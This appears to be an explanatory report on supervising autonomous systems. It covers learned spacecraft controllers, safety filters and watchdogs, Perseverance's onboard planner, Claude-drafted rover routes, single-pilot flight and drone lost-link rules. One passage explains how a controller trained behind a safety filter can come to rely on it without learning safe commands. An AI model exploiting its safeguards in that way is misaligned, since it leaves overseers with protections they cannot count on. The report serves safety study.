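The satellite calculated its pointing accuracy by adding up gyroscope readings, with no star tracker to correct them. A constant gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees per second would shift the attitude estimate by 1.2 degrees in two minutes, and the telemetry would still record a success. The flights therefore tested whether the controller could bring the estimated attitude to the target, but not whether the satellite actually pointed there.

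In the first test, the learned controller took an average of 66 seconds to settle in orbit, compared with 34 in matching simulations. The real wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, or stuck near zero speed, and one wheel's speed reading falsely jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute. The team had modelled none of this and chose not to correct the simulation so they could see whether the network would cope, which it did, though more slowly.

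The Safety Cage never triggered, so the flights tested the controller but not the shutdown. Shutting down is a good fallback for InnoCube because the satellite has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. The software can stop sending commands and wait for an operator. Operators can change the limits by radio, so they could easily test the shutdown by lowering the rotation limit to 1 degree per second and ordering a large turn.

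### Astrobee

Astrobee is a 30-centimetre cube that uses fans to fly inside the space station. On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced Astrobee's standard motion controller with a neural network for about seven minutes. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the flight.

The training method made a large difference. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) first trained a network directly on random target positions. In simulation, it got within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of the target in only about 10% of trials. They trained another with a curriculum of 22 levels of increasing difficulty, which began with one fixed move and gradually varied the target's position and orientation and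 the robot's mass. This network succeeded in 92% of trials and was the one they flew.

Astrobee undocked, turned both ways, moved half a metre and lined up with its dock. On the first attempt to redock, its position error exceeded a preset threshold, and the software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started another attempt, and Astrobee docked successfully during a loss of signal.

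This is the best flight evidence so far that a backup controller can protect a machine from a failure under learned control. The failure was unplanned, and the software detected and contained it without help. However, one success is little evidence of how reliable the switch is, and a slow robot in a cabin is easy to make safe because it can stop.

The suspected cause also weakens the result. Chapin and colleagues think Astrobee may have misjudged its position, but they could not confirm or rule this out from their data. They had replaced only the controller, so the standard controller relied on the same position estimate as the learned one. It could hold Astrobee steady relative to that estimate but could not independently correct the estimate.

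A failed manoeuvre was not very surprising. If each of the eight manoeuvres had a 92% chance of success, at least one would fail in 49% of such sessions. The comparison is rough, because most of the flight manoeuvres were simpler than the simulated ones.

In a simulation of undocking, the standard controller that the network replaced finished closer to the target and kept the robot's orientation steadier than the network did. The case for the network rests on possible future benefits. Chapin and colleagues hope that engineers will be able to train new behaviour and send it to the robot within hours, and that training on many variations will prepare a robot for changes such as a failed thruster.

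### Sun avoidance on a CubeSat

The CubeSat's network grew out of Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme on learned spacecraft control. The network had less direct control than the other two because it chose which direction the satellite should point, and the existing attitude system moved the wheels.

The task combined two requirements. The satellite had to point within 30 degrees of a direction set by the mission and stay at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. These can conflict. If the Sun is s degrees from the mission direction, a satellite that keeps its distance from the Sun can get no closer to the mission direction than 45 − s degrees. Both requirements are therefore possible only if

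45 − s ≤ 30, or s ≥ 15

As the Sun approached the mission direction, the network turned the satellite away. At about 1,250 seconds, the satellite was more than 30 degrees from the mission direction, but it stayed more than 45 degrees from the Sun. Giving up the task to protect the sensor was the right choice, and no controller could have met both requirements once the Sun was within 15 degrees of the mission direction.

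After the flight, Hobbs and colleagues compared the data with simple simulations, processor tests and hardware tests that used the flight's actual starting conditions. The satellite's attitude in these tests usually differed from the flight data by less than 5 degrees. This supports the staged approach, but reproducing a flight is easier than predicting one, because the exact starting conditions are unknown before launch. Ground tests before launch can therefore give only trends and a likely range.

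Hobbs and colleagues leave evaluating their run-time limits to later work. Their published results cover the controller, so they do not show how often the limits intervened or whether the limits would have stopped a dangerous command.

### A watchdog for the network

Hobbs and colleagues do test the watchdog they propose for spotting a network's declining performance. Their version, called BetterNet, works as follows:

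1. Engineers run the controller in simulation and record the values inside the network, along with whether the satellite meets its requirements.
2. They fit a statistical model that links those internal values to success or failure.
3. During a mission, the model uses the network's current values to estimate the chance of success.
4. A separate outlier score rises if the values look unlike those in the simulations, which would make the estimate less trustworthy.

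Hobbs and colleagues tested the watchdog on the CubeSat's flight data. The performance it predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the satellite lost its mission pointing. The outlier score stayed low, which suggests that the situation resembled the simulations.

At Mars, a reply from Earth takes at least 6.2 minutes (372 seconds), so the onboard software would have to respond to a 350-second warning.

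The result is promising, but a simpler method might have done as well. The Sun's path is predictable, so ordinary software could calculate well in advance when the Sun would come within 15 degrees of the mission direction. A watchdog would be more valuable for failures that cannot be calculated in advance. One correct warning also does not show how often the watchdog would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

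### An AI pilot without a clear label

In August 2026, Shield AI (2026), a US defence technology company, announced that its Hivemind software had run in space for the first time, on a NOVI Space satellite in low Earth orbit, in a test with NOVI and Sedaro. Military Periscope's *Shield AI and Sedaro Test Artificial Intelligence on NOVI Satellite* (2026) summarises the announcement and reports 189 commands over 24 hours, covering imagery, spacecraft health and pointing.

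That is one command every 7.6 minutes on average, which is closer to the pace of planning than of wheel control. The company's own announcement is good evidence that the software flew, but the name "AI pilot" does not establish that a trained network made the decisions, and the number of commands does not measure their safety. The test is better treated as a demonstration of onboard autonomy than as another flight of a learned controller.

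### The same controller with and without a filter

Flights rarely isolate the effect of a safety mechanism, because operators cannot repeat the same dangerous situation with the protection turned off, as they can in simulation. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) trained a network in simulation to turn a spacecraft without pointing its telescope into a forbidden zone, such as the area around the Sun. They placed the zone across the shortest route to the target and penalised the network during training for approaching the zone.

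They then tested the network in 10,000 simulated turns, both alone and with a safety filter based on a control barrier function. They also tried the filter at a much more cautious setting.

| Result | No filter | Filter | Very cautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that entered the forbidden zone | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |
| Turns that never settled on the target | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |
| Average time to settle | 27.8 s | 28.5 s | 37.2 s |

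The network is the same throughout, so this experiment tests the safety mechanism directly. With the training penalty alone, there were 266 violations. Adding the filter eliminated them all and lengthened the average turn by less than a second. The filter's cautious setting prevented no further violations, but it made turns about a third slower than with no filter and more than doubled the share of turns that never settled. Designers therefore have good reason to add a filter to a network trained with penalties, and to tune it carefully.

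However, the test conditions were easy. The simulation included no outside disturbances, and the spacecraft's mass distribution was the same as in training. Zero violations in 10,000 turns puts the failure rate below about 0.03% under those conditions, but it does not show how the filter would perform with a faulty gyroscope or a wheel that ignored commands for 20 seconds.

### Can a network come to depend on its filter?

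Yang and Ben-Larbi added the filter only after training. Some engineers train with a filter already in place, which Hobbs and colleagues say can speed up learning by keeping the simulated machine in safe states. But training may then never expose the network to the consequences of its own bad commands.

When the vehicle is 8 metres from a wall and approaching it at 4 metres per second, it is at the highest speed from which it can stop. If the network outputs a full-thrust command, the filter brakes instead, while a full-braking command passes through unchanged. The vehicle moves the same way and earns the same reward in both cases, so training does not push the network towards braking. Without the filter, a network that had settled on full thrust would crash the vehicle.

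A simple remedy is to charge the network for every correction:

r′ = r − β |command sent − command requested|

Here β sets the penalty for relying on the filter. With β at 1, a controller loses 2 points if it requests full thrust (1) when the filter sends full braking (−1), and none if it requests full braking itself. Training now favours the safe command, even though the filter still prevents the crash.

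Engineers can check whether networks depend on the filter with an ablation study, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. They train some networks with the filter and others without it, then test both groups with the filter on and off. If the networks trained with the filter break more limits than the others once it is off, they have come to depend on it. Repeating the training from several random starting points matters because the result from one unlucky network could otherwise be mistaken for a general effect.

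Yang and Ben-Larbi's experiment covers only a network trained without the filter, so it doesn't show how training with the filter would change the results. One version of the InnoCube network was trained without the flight caps on wheel speed and torque, and a later version was trained with them. Both flew only with the caps in place, so the flights don't show how either version would behave without them.

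The network's dependence on the filter matters less if the filter always works, although a network that constantly relies on the filter will test the filter's assumptions more often. Dependence matters most when a sensor fault forces the filter to shut down. The network can then acceptably take full control only if tests with the filter off have shown that the network can stay safe.

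## How do ground teams supervise a rover they cannot watch?

The learned controllers that have flown in space worked for minutes at a time, but hand-written autonomous software has managed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars for years. Signal delay rules out live control, so people supervise the rover before it acts, by choosing its tasks and setting limits, and afterwards, by studying what it did. In between, it usually works alone for one to three Martian days, or sols. (A sol is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth.)

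Until October 2023, operators fixed the start time of every activity and left spare time between activities in case one overran. If they allowed two hours for a drive and it took 90 minutes, the rover sat idle for half an hour, awake and using energy. The rover's onboard planner now chooses the start times within limits that the operators set. The planner is a conventional search program, not a neural network.

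### One planning cycle

A plan for a single sol takes the team just under six hours on average, according to Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*. (Mars 2020 is the name of Perseverance's mission.) The work runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers check the rover's position, battery charge and temperatures in the latest data.
2. Scientists and engineers choose the activities. They give each one a time window, list what must happen before it, and mark it as mandatory or optional.
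3. Planning software on Earth, which uses the same algorithms as the rover, works out the most likely schedule.
4. An emulator of the rover's software runs the commands, and the team checks them against the mission's flight rules.
5. People approve the plan and send it.
6. The rover carries out the plan and revises the schedule as conditions change.
7. The team compares the results with the plan and starts the next one from there.

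*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes the limits that operators send with each plan. The table lists these limits beside the rover's own choices. The last row covers driving, which separate software handles.

| Matter | What people set beforehand | What the rover decides | What people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Lowest battery charge allowed, and the charge that must remain at the end | When to sleep and wake, and whether it can afford optional work | Actual charge against the prediction |
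| Time | Windows and order of activities | Exact start times | Activities that ran late or not at all |
| Data | How much new data the plan may add | Whether an activity still fits | The data received |
| Heat | Expected temperatures and heating times | When to switch heaters on | Actual temperatures |
| Driving | Waypoints, keep-out zones, and limits on tilt and slip | The path around obstacles | Position, slip and the cause of any stop |

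Suppose operators require the battery to be at least 60% charged at the end of the day, and the mandatory work should leave it at 61%. An optional set of photographs would use 3 percentage points, so the planner leaves it out. If the drive then ends early and saves 4 points, the planner can add the photographs and still finish at 62%.

If the limits on an activity's timing are too tight, the rover may drop the activity when heating a motor takes longer than expected. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of leeway, the planning software on Earth therefore adds a dummy activity 20 minutes earlier, which makes the rover wake and start heating sooner. This uses more energy but makes the rover less likely to drop the activity.

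The planner cannot command motors or instruments directly. Instead, it starts command sequences that people have written, and the rover's other software checks them exactly as it would check a plan from Earth. The planner also has no control over the times reserved for communication. When it requests sleep, the software first confirms that the rover will be awake for its next contact. The planner thus acts as a primary controller under run-time assurance, and these checks already protected the rover against human mistakes.

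### Building a schedule without going back

The rover's processor runs at 133 megahertz and divides its time among about 90 software tasks, so scheduling has to take little computation. The planner schedules one activity at a time and never goes back to change an earlier choice. For each activity, it starts with the activity's time window, removes the times that would break a limit on power, energy or anything else, and picks a start time from what remains.

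A planner that never moves an activity it has already placed can produce a poor schedule. Suppose two activities each need the camera mast for an hour. Photographs of the sky can start at any time from 10:00 to 14:00, but a laser measurement must start at 10:00. If the planner places the photographs first, it will probably put them at 10:00, leaving no room for the measurement. A program that backtracked would move the photographs to 11:00, but in the worst case it might have to consider every possible order, and 20 activities have about 2.4 billion billion orders. The team instead accounts for the order in which the planner considers activities, and can use the simulation on Earth to find a clash like this one before sending the plan.

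The planner builds a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, when one ends much earlier or later than expected, or when a timer triggers it. Between these times, a separate program checks for smaller deviations about once a second. It can start the next activity early if the rover is idle, delay one that is not ready, and cancel one that has waited too long.

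*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) explains how the engineers proved that the scheduling algorithm always terminates. They showed that the size of the input limits the work in every part of the algorithm. One part calculated when to start a heater so that a motor would be warm in time. An early version used repeated approximation, which might go on indefinitely, so the engineers replaced it with a lookup table, which takes a fixed number of steps.

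The proof shows that the algorithm cannot run forever, but not that the schedule it produces is good. The proof also does not cover the rest of the software, where a deadlock like the one on Deep Space 1 could still occur.

The team also estimated how much verification each possible algorithm would need, and sometimes gave up performance to reduce it. While the planner is calculating, it does not change the next stretch of the existing schedule, so that activities can start on time. Engineers built a model that could adjust the length of this stretch by predicting how long the calculation would take. They decided that the gain did not justify the extra software and testing, and used a fixed length on the rover. Chien adds that the planner's behaviour had to make sense to rover operators with no training in AI.

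### Two years of tests

Development began in 2016, and the formal test campaign started in October 2021. Flexible schedules are hard to test because each added activity multiplies the number of possible outcomes. A plan with ten activities that can each finish early, on time or late has 59,049 possible outcomes.

The engineers therefore concentrated on testing one capability at a time. They also took plans that Perseverance had already carried out, converted them to the new format and ran them. In July and November 2022 they tested the whole system on a full-scale model of the rover at JPL. They ran three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023 and a final rehearsal on the model in August. More than 150 staff had taken the training course by the time the planner took over on 5 October 2023.

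The daily checks on Earth also became simpler. Hazelrig and colleagues had first expected to simulate a wide range of possible outcomes for every plan, but they now simulate only the most likely one, approve the plan and deal with problems as they arise. They argue that ordinary constraints rule out most surprises. For example, the cameras mostly work in daylight, and three instruments share one mast. This approach is sensible for a parked or slow-moving rover, where a surprise usually means losing a few hours or an activity, but it would be reckless for a landing, which can't be repeated.

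### What the planner has achieved

By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, during which the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores. No anomaly had forced the team back to the old method. Assuming every plan carried the same independent risk, the chance of a forced return was below about 0.8% per plan, with 95% confidence. According to Chien's 2026 talk of the same name, the totals had passed 400 plans and 700 sols by December, with an average of 16 schedule revisions a day.

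Operators still use the old method when the rover is in safe mode, during software updates, and when the Sun blocks contact with Earth. They also agreed on reasons for going back to it, including persistently long planning shifts and any odd behaviour in the heating system.

The planner also had software flaws, and in its first year the team filed five anomaly reports involving them. In two of these cases, the rover missed an activity, once because the activity was never scheduled and once because the rover rejected a plan file. Neither case threatened the rover, which suggests that the planner's narrow authority worked as intended.

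According to a paper cited in Aerospace America's October 2026 article *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet*, the planner raised science productivity by more than 10%. Chien's earlier figures, from an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, also show a gain: 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the planned work. That figure does not include the benefit of saved energy, which lets the team skip some days of recharging the battery. Gaines credits the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in its first year.

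*The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also focuses on wasted time and energy. All these engineers worked on the planner or its introduction. A gain of around a tenth is believable because the old schedules contained so much idle time. But nobody could run the same days on Mars with both methods, so the exact size of the gain depends on an estimate of what the rover would otherwise have done.

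### How the rover drives itself

Separate autonomous software handles driving. Human planners set waypoints and draw keep-out zones around areas the rover should avoid. As it drives, the rover takes pairs of images, builds a map of the ground ahead and picks a path. It also uses visual odometry, which measures the rover's movement by tracking rocks and other features from one image to the next.

Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance driven in each mode up to December 2025.

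| Mode | What happens at an obstacle | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The rover steers around it | 75.3% |
| Guarded | The rover stops | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | The rover follows the path from Earth regardless | 23.4% |

The same paper puts the autonomous share at over 90%, but its own breakdown supports about three-quarters. The rover has chosen its own path for nearly 32 kilometres. On 19 June 2025, it drove 411.7 metres in one sol, 98% of it in avoidance mode. In October 2026, Perseverance broke the off-world distance record after driving more than 45 kilometres, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

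Several conditions stop a drive. In guarded mode, an obstacle is enough. Mercer (2026), in *AI for Science*, shows such a stop in front of a rock in June 2021. A drive also stops if visual odometry keeps failing, if a motor draws too much current, or if the wheels slip too much. Slip is the share of wheel movement that does not carry the rover forward:

slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance the wheels rolled)

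On a sandy slope of about 20 degrees, the rover's wheel slip exceeded 94%, meaning it moved less than 60 centimetres for every 10 metres its wheels rolled. The science team chose to go elsewhere.

Stopping gives the ground team time to find another way. In September and October 2024, many drives ended early because the onboard software detected that the rover was slipping on a slope that had looked easy in the images. The planners noticed rocks poking through the sand on the northern side, guessed that this side would be less slippery, and got the rover there partly by driving it backwards and across the slope.

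### Changing a limit after the fact

Review often leads the team to change a limit. When Perseverance landed, its navigation software could not choose routes tilted by more than 16 degrees. That limit suited the crater floor, but steeper and rockier ground made autonomous driving impossible for two months in 2024. The engineers simulated many drives with a higher limit before raising it.

Late in 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry repeatedly failed. This stretch produced 42% of the mission's visual odometry failures up to December 2025. After two drives stopped early, the planners turned off the usual protection for the third. They required only one successful measurement every 20 metres, because the rover's design specifications indicated that it could free itself after its wheels had turned that far without progress. The ground had also proved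 firm. Failures continued for the first 26 metres, then the view improved and the measurements returned to normal.

This exception was reasonable because the planners kept a looser limit in place and had evidence about the ground. It also shows that a limit on the rover is only as reliable as the team's judgement. Onboard software that could switch off its own protections whenever they got in the way would be much more dangerous.

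The engineers distinguish the risk of damage from the risk of a harmless stop. In July 2025, scientists wanted to grind a patch on a rock so small that it might turn under the drill. The team decided that a turning rock could interrupt the work but not break anything, and went ahead. The rock moved and the arm's force limit stopped the drill, but by then the patch was deep enough to study.

Keep-out zones, like the hazard map for Bennu, depend on an accurate position estimate. In February 2026, Perseverance corrected its own position for the first time by matching its images to a map made from orbit. The processor that does this has faulty memory, so the software repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. Repetition catches random memory errors, but both runs use the same images and map, so an error in the images or the map could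 go undetected.

### Routes drafted by a language model

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following routes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had planned on Earth. Claude did not steer the rover, see what its cameras recorded on the way or make any decision on Mars.

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model used orbital images and ground-slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a path of waypoints. Anthropic adds that JPL's engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's planning language.

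Engineers on Earth then tested the routes by running the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checking more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted position. Human drivers also reviewed the plans and made small changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed them the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided that part of the route into shorter segments.

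Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* points out that the rover's usual navigation software took over between waypoints on Mars. If Claude had put a waypoint behind a boulder, and both the simulation and the drivers had missed the problem, that software could still have steered around the boulder or stopped.

The demonstration is good evidence that a language model can draft a usable route, but weak evidence about how often it would make a dangerous mistake. Two successes rule out only failure rates above about 78%, with 95% confidence, and the drivers' corrections to the plan contributed to those successes. A better test would be to have the model plan hundreds of past drives and compare its routes with what the rover found there. This would cost little and put nothing at risk.

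Anthropic reports that the engineers expect this method to halve route-planning time. The method's safety will then depend partly on how carefully drivers review the routes. Drivers have to study the ground closely when they plan a route themselves, but they may look less carefully when they receive a plausible finished route, particularly after many good ones.

### A mission with no commands from Earth

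According to *Without a single command from the ground* (Wall, 2026), the US asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to launch its Autonomy-1 spacecraft in 2027 and have it complete its whole mission without commands from the ground after it separates from the rocket.

Under a strict ban on commands after launch, people would still set the goals and limits, but they would have to finish beforehand. Perseverance's team can correct a bad limit the next day, whereas AstroForge could apply what it learned only to its next spacecraft. The ban would also rule out a recovery like the one New Horizons made before it reached Pluto.

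AstroForge has some reason to want a spacecraft that can operate without commands from Earth. Aerospace America reported that the company lost its Odin spacecraft to a communications failure about a day after launch in February 2025. An autonomous spacecraft could carry on after such a failure, although nobody would learn the result if its transmitter had failed too. The company can also take more risk than NASA, because its next asteroid mission, DeepSpace-2, should cost about $10 million, while Perseverance is a multibillion-dollar rover with no replacement.

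A spacecraft's ability to fly without commands is valuable, but refusing to send any adds little to that ability. AstroForge could keep a working command link, use it only if the spacecraft was in danger, and record each time its engineers would otherwise have stepped in. The company would learn as much about the software and might save the spacecraft.

### Should teams delegate more?

Mission engineers mostly favour delegating more to rovers. Vandi Verma, a JPL roboticist, expects AI tools to help rovers drive kilometres at a time with less work for operators. The rover collected its first rock sample under the onboard planner a week after switching to it, although sceptics had told the planner's designers that sampling would be too complex and risky for it.

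Staffing problems strengthen their case. The team that runs Perseverance's wheels, arm and drill lost 25 people, just over half its members, in about a year, and replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts. In January 2025, wildfires near JPL halted the rover's operations for twelve days. The planner could not take the team's place, because it only schedules activities that people have chosen.

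Hazelrig and colleagues also give good reasons for caution. The planner fails in unfamiliar ways, which unsettle experienced operators more than a simple command error would. The team uses three models of the rover's power that still do not fully agree, and hidden workarounds in the heating software can make its behaviour look physically impossible. Operators put up with this because the benefits are large. They would probably find a learned planner even harder to trust.

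Outside the missions, The Planetary Report, the Planetary Society's magazine, warns that AI methods can be hard to trust and that much must be settled before AI commands a mission. In *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, Tremper (2026) judges that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknown and keep human travellers safe. These broad judgements about future missions do not count against a planner that decides when to photograph a rock. The review by Lu and colleagues, which found few learned controllers tested in orbit, is stronger independent evidence.

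How much to delegate should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether people could correct it later. Start times, heating and draft routes are good candidates, because a poor choice usually wastes only a few hours and the next review can catch it. Permission to loosen a safety limit is a poor candidate. The planners who switched off the odometry check knew the rover's design, remembered two earlier drives on the same ground and had time to debate the decision. Software that made the same exception would need that information on board, as well as a second limit it could not change.

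## How does aviation keep a human in charge of automatic flight?

Autopilots fly airliners through most of the cruise, and many drones follow routes without anyone steering them. Unlike a Mars rover's operators, the people in charge of an aircraft can usually step in while it is flying. A pilot in the cockpit has no signal delay, but must still notice a problem, understand it and act quickly enough to prevent harm.

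### The pilot as fallback

When an autopilot loses data it needs, it typically disconnects, sounds a warning and leaves the pilots to fly. The crew then acts as a backup controller that can handle situations the programmers didn't anticipate, but the time pilots need to take over varies.

People are poor at watching for rare events. In a 1948 experiment, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. The volunteers missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. In October 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots absorbed in their laptops flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis, their destination. The autopilot was working normally, so nothing in the aircraft's behaviour drew their attention back.

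Surprise is a separate problem, because it affects pilots who are paying attention. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers also switched off the stall protection because the airspeed readings were unreliable. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The readings soon recovered, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard died.

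The captain had been resting and returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half into the emergency. By then the aircraft was falling, and he had not seen how the stall began.

Better automation can make the handover harder by making it rarer. If an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly once in 10,000 hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will experience this about once every twelve years. Simulator training can supply the missing practice, but pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warned more generally that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

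### Could one pilot do the job?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this could be as safe as having both pilots at the controls. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the results. Pilots may already take turns napping in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The proposed rest periods would last two to two and a half hours.

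The researchers first described what two pilots do in normal flight and in emergencies such as fires, engine failures and hijackings. They then used earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey and two simulator experiments to work out what would change in each case if one pilot were asleep. The experiment in an A320 simulator tested the effects of sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the one in an A350 simulator tested how lone pilots handled failures.

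| What a second pilot provides | Difficulty in replacing it |
|---|---|
| Noticing that the other pilot is incapacitated | A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average, and existing sensors are less accurate |
| Checking decisions | A lone pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned |
| Taking over | Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes |
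| Covering for short absences | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks, on average |

At 250 metres per second, an airliner covers about 22 kilometres in 90 seconds and 525 kilometres in 35 minutes. A working autopilot can keep it safe for that long in quiet conditions. The danger is that a second problem, such as a fire, arises while one pilot is incapacitated and the other is barely awake.

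Some results favoured the proposal. Lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable, though they were bored. Crews also handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But this test was easy because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment also had few participants. Crews reported that it was hard to work as a team again after the interruption.

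AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the study's conclusion that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, cites the study in arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The study doesn't establish this broader claim, because the researchers could not judge the systems that manufacturers plan to add without details, which the manufacturers had not shared. Two pilots at the controls can also both misunderstand what is happening, as they did on Air France 447.

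Still, the burden of proof is on those who want to remove a protection that works, and they have not met it. Rutten and colleagues also expect little economic benefit unless regulators relax the limits on pilots' working hours, so even a small added risk is harder to justify.

### What a drone does when its link fails

A drone's operator is on the far end of a radio link, so the drone needs a fallback for losing the operator as well. Suppose a drone is inspecting a power line 3 kilometres from its base and flying at 15 metres per second when the link fails. A typical procedure has five steps:

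1. **Detection.** If the software treats the link as lost after five seconds of silence, the drone travels 75 metres before it reacts.
2. **Waiting.** It hovers for perhaps 30 seconds in case the link returns. A fixed-wing drone circles instead.
3. **Route.** It climbs above nearby obstacles and follows a route that the operator loaded before take-off. A large drone also changes its transponder code to 7400, which marks it as a lost-link aircraft on air traffic controllers' screens.
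4. **Landing.** It reaches its base after about 200 seconds and lands, or goes to an alternative site. If the link returns on the way, the operator can take back control.
5. **Termination.** If the drone can't navigate or is about to leave its permitted area, it ends the flight by cutting its motors or opening a parachute.

Each step depends on settings that can be wrong. A drone that flies straight home at its current height may hit a hill, but one that climbs too high may enter airspace used by crewed aircraft. The battery must also hold enough charge for the wait, the climb and the return from any point on the route.

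Flight termination means deliberately destroying a drone to protect people, so planners need to know where it will fall. The European method for assessing drone risk divides the surroundings into zones, and the drone normally stays in the innermost one. If it strays into the next zone, a recovery procedure, such as returning home, is used to bring it back. If it is about to leave that zone too, the flight is terminated, and the drone should come down inside a surrounding buffer.

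A simple rule is that the buffer should be at least as wide as the drone's height above the ground. Without air resistance, a drone that cuts its motors at 100 metres falls for about 4.5 seconds. At 15 metres per second, it travels 68 metres horizontally in that time, which is within a 100-metre buffer. At 30 metres per second, it travels 135 metres, so a fast drone needs a wider buffer or a parachute.

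The procedure for a lost link can itself fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from following its return route, and it flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control. Interference can also block satellite navigation along with the control link, so a drone needs another way to navigate or a safe place to come down immediately.

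Figures on how often links fail are scarce, and most public data are about crashes. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that links failed or were disrupted in more than a quarter of the worst crashes of large US military drones. This figure doesn't give the failure rate per flight because it excludes flights that lost the link but landed safely. The link problems also may not have caused all of those crashes.

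Even a low rate would make lost links routine for a big operator. If each drone lost its link once every 100 flight hours, 1,000 drones flying five hours a day would have 50 lost links a day. With that many, a drone company could find most of the faults in its lost-link procedure within weeks. Spacecraft operators have fewer chances to find such faults because their recovery commands rarely run in flight.

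### Who may fly a drone out of sight?

In the United States, Part 107, the ordinary rule for small commercial drones, requires the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight. Flights beyond the pilot's sight need a waiver or exemption, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). After Hurricane Helene, the restriction hampered flights that could have surveyed long stretches of flooded road or carried supplies to isolated communities, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes.

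The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, a 2025 proposal known as Part 108, would make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine. Drones would stay at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and take off from sites with controlled access. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, operators would need approval for each area, a hazard assessment before flight and adequate radio coverage, with particular attention to lost links. The proposal also moves responsibility from individual remote pilots to a company's operations supervisor, while flight coordinators watch the drones and step in when necessary.

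The rule is not yet in force. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final version is legally due by 7 December 2026 and was still under government review on 3 December.

Its most disputed part would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some airspace. This suits drones that detect other aircraft by their broadcasts, but the pilot of a light aircraft would have to avoid something small and hard to see. The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January, and the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

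European rules already allow drones to fly beyond the pilot's sight, under conditions that depend on the risk. For most operations, the operator submits a risk assessment and the national authority approves the flights. A simpler route covers a standard scenario over ground that the operator controls, where the drone may fly up to 1 kilometre from the pilot, or 2 kilometres if observers are watching the airspace. Under either route, the operator does not have to steer by hand but must have a plan for keeping the drone inside its permitted area.

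### How much authority may a learned component have?

To certify ordinary aircraft software, engineers link each requirement to the code that meets it and to the tests that check it. They cannot do this for a neural network, so regulators need another kind of evidence, and more of it when a human is less able to correct the network. EASA's March 2024 guidance sorts AI systems by how much authority their user keeps.

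| Level | What the AI system does | Human authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a human decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions that the user can check and override | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts, while the user can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can override it for safety after an alert | Limited |
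| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

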